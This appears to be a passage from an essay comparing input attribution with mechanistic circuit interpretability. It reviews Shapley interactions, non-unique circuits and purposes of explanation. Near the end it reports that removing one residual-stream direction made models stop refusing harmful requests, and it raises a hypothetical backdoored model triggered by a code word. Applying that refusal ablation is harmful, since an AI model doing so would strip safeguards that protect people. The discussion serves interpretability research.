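Trained models with similar accuracy can differ inside. He et al. studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. All ten versions completed indirect object sentences with 91% to 99% accuracy. The study counted a set of heads as sufficient if replacing their outputs with those from another prompt made the model give that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had one head in two versions, two heads in four versions and three heads in three. In the remaining version, no pair was sufficient and the smallest set the search found had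 five. This supports the second premise only approximately, because equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal payoffs on masked prompts.

### Players inside the network

An attribution to a network's internal parts can depend on its mechanism. In the left-first network, the final step receives two values, x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃. If these are the players and the baseline is a random bit, each has a Shapley value of 1/4 at (1, 0, 0). The final step's two inputs in the right-first network also get 1/4 each, because both networks end with the same operation. The networks differ in what their intermediate values depend on.

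A second game can reveal this difference. Its players are the input bits, its payoff is the intermediate value, and its baseline is again random bits.

| Shapley values for the intermediate value at (1, 0, 0) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Right-first | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Counting | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Together, the two games recover the order of operations. This is a good reply to the original argument, but the researcher must know which internal value to use as the payoff. The original argument also applies within each step, because anything that computes x₁ XOR x₂, including a stored table, has the same scores in the first row.

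The researcher also has to choose the right units. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that a mechanism may involve only a few learned features but many attention heads, for example. It treats the choice of units as a hypothesis about the mechanism.

Even with the right units, an attribution score doesn't show what a part contains. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three digits. If one location holds the sum of the first two, replacing its value on the input (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6) should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A high attribution for that location would show that it matters, but wouldn't be enough to predict the output of 12.

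### Ruling mechanisms out

Attributions can exclude a mechanism even when they can't identify one. Suppose the players' contributions simply add, so the payoff is a constant c plus a number aᵢ for each player present. The dividend of players 1 and 2 is then

$$(c+a_1+a_2)-(c+a_1)-(c+a_2)+c=0,$$

and the dividends of larger coalitions are zero for the same reason. A nonzero dividend for two or more players therefore rules out every additive way of computing the payoff. In the parity game with random replacement, the triple's dividend of 1/2 also rules out any sum of terms that each use only one or two bits. Nobody has to look inside the network to draw these conclusions.

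However, they apply only to the payoff. The counting network adds the three bits, and the interaction arises when it turns the total into a parity. The scale of the payoff also matters, as it did with perplexity. Two words that add independently to the log odds of an answer can still interact in their effect on its probability.

An attribution can also disprove the claim that a model ignores a word, because the claim is false if adding the word to even one coalition changes the payoff.

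### Circuits are underdetermined too

Circuit explanations have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to search exhaustively for explanations, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute the XOR of two bits. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. A circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

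Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer.

The 85 circuits are easy to understand in terms of games, because many coalitions can have the same payoff. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a smaller example, an OR gate in which A and B both copy the input. Either one alone is enough for a faithful circuit, so two circuits tie for smallest. Intervening on one component at a time singles out the circuit that contains both. When the input is 0, setting B to 1 changes the model's output to 1 but has no effect on a circuit that leaves B out.

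The 159 matches are a harder problem, because they had already passed a test based on interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves under fairly general assumptions that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the researcher may use arbitrarily complicated functions of the activations. For example, suppose a layer still holds all three bits of a parity problem separately. A complicated enough function can read x₂ XOR x₃ from that layer even if the network never computes it, and changing the activations to alter this value will have exactly the predicted effect on the output, so the match will pass the test.

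Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear functions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a nonlinear form, although small recurrent networks can do so. The restriction therefore seems reasonable for language models, but the results of swaps depend on it.

Counting the explanations also overstates how much they conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may hold the same value in both. Both explanations would then be correct but incomplete.

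The problem also occurs in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible subsets of edges that some produce nearly the same output by coincidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across inputs but overlapped heavily with circuits for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between inputs.

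Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Another is to set stricter criteria, such as requiring a circuit to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, since a rival explanation with one extra neuron isn't obviously wrong. It may also be impossible to find a single correct explanation. Similarly, in physics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

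Work by He and colleagues suggests a further reply, which is to make claims that can be true without a unique circuit. For example, "Some set of at most two heads is sufficient" is true even if several pairs are sufficient. They tested 223 such claims in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of them with 32 to about 45,000 interventions each. Their stopping rule limits the chance of confirming a false claim to 5%. The usual practice of estimating success rates from a batch of prompts is less reliable. In tests on GPT-2 models, estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims 38% of the time when the claims were off by half a percentage point.

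Circuits are therefore less certain than a single diagram suggests, but internal experiments still reveal more than input attributions do. For example, a single internal swap can distinguish the left-first network from the right-first one, which is impossible with masked inputs alone.

### How the approaches fit together

Butler and colleagues call the question of which combinations of inputs matter "a vital precursor and complement" to research on mechanisms. Interactions can help researchers design a patching experiment, which needs a second prompt that changes the right words. For the altered trolley problem, a researcher could patch activations between the original prompt and one that replaces the four interacting words with synonyms. But this step is optional, since Wang and colleagues chose the indirect object task by hand and found its circuit without calculating any word interactions.

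*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues for a single framework covering attribution to inputs, training data and model components. Methods for all three remove or change parts, use gradients, or fit a linear approximation. In the work surveyed, only attribution to inputs and training data used second derivatives, which research on model components could borrow. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' interaction effect for attention heads, which depends on second derivatives, has since shown that they are useful there too.

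The framework is convincing for methods that assign scores, but it is less useful for other parts of a circuit explanation, such as what information a head passes on. Zhang and colleagues note that the three kinds of attribution answer different questions. For example, attribution to inputs may not show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while attribution to components finds neurons that encode biased patterns.

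Christoph Molnar, who writes textbooks on interpretable machine learning, argues in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that mechanistic interpretability has not produced practical benefits for people who use language models, and that attribution to inputs is a practical alternative. Attribution treats the model as a classifier that chooses the next token, so it doesn't require access to the weights. But explaining one token takes at least a couple of hundred runs of the model, and explaining a six-token answer to an eight-token prompt produces 48 scores. Some commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities, which makes the scores cruder.

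Molnar is right about users who can only send prompts to a model, because they can't patch its activations or train probes on them. The broader claim that mechanistic work has delivered little is harder to accept. For example, He et al. removed one direction from the residual streams of five models that had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests. The refusal rates fell to 1.4% or less, which matters to anyone who releases a model's weights.

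Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, judge methods by whether their explanations are good enough for a particular purpose and audience. Their framework has five tiers, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. They use it to grade SPEX and CD-T, a method that finds circuits of attention heads.

| Tier | Main requirement | SPEX | CD-T |
|---|---|---|---|
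| 1 | The model is accurate, and the explanation is true to it and relevant to the task | Partial | Partial |
| 2 | Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | The explanations are stable and mean the same to everyone involved | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4 | The method works on many datasets and tasks | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | Explanations lead to new actions whose benefits an experiment confirms | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |

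Yu helped develop both methods, which makes the low grades more credible. The lowest grade for SPEX may still be slightly harsh. Sanchez and Yu considered its use on HotpotQA, but in the trolley example the interactions SPEX found led to a change of wording that almost eliminated the error, which is a small example of what the fifth tier requires.

The assessment of CD-T shows that a mechanism isn't always the most useful explanation. Researchers applied the method to a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, and urologists reviewed the words that attention heads in the resulting circuit attended to most. Sanchez and Yu object that the circuit describes the flow of computation, not a clinical reason for the grade. A urologist may learn more from the words in the report that affected the grade.

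### What each purpose requires

Checking what a particular answer relied on requires knowing only how the model's output depends on its input. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a model's diagnosis would change if the patient had not mentioned a headache. The answer is the same for any two models with the same payoffs, even if their mechanisms differ. Attributions can help the doctor choose which symptoms to test, and running the model again without the headache then shows whether the diagnosis changes for that prompt.

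Pruning and steering also require only dependence, in this case of the model's behaviour on its internal parts. In the refusal experiment, removing one direction stops the models from refusing, but this doesn't explain how they recognize a harmful request. *Mechanistic Tomography* makes the general point that successfully steering a model doesn't identify the circuit behind its behaviour.

Explaining a system to a regulator may require an attribution or a mechanism, depending on the question. If a rule forbids using certain information, testing how the output depends on that information may be enough. A claim about how the model reaches its decisions requires a mechanism, and the evidence for it must hold across reasonable analysis choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so two honest analysts could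 submit different explanations of the same model.

The clearest reason to study mechanisms is to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The left-first and counting networks agree on all eight ordinary inputs and have the same attributions when the baselines are bits. Only someone who knew how they compute parity could predict that they differ at (1/2, 1/2, 0).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, argues that safety-critical uses require knowledge of a model's internal mechanism as well as its behaviour. For example, a model might behave normally unless the prompt contains a certain code word. Removing words from prompts that don't contain the code word will never reveal this trigger. But a circuit found on those prompts could miss it too, because the parts of the model that respond to the code word may be inactive.

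There is little direct evidence that circuits predict behaviour on new kinds of input better than attributions do. The best example is Wang and colleagues' prediction about repeated names, which did not strictly require the circuit. Kadu and colleagues showed that single-component patching can miss interactions between components, and predictions from a circuit that leaves these out may be wrong when several parts change together.

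Further training can also make a circuit out of date. In one of the Pythia runs, accuracy on indirect objects stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Someone relying on a circuit from an earlier checkpoint could not have told from the model's accuracy that the mechanism had changed.
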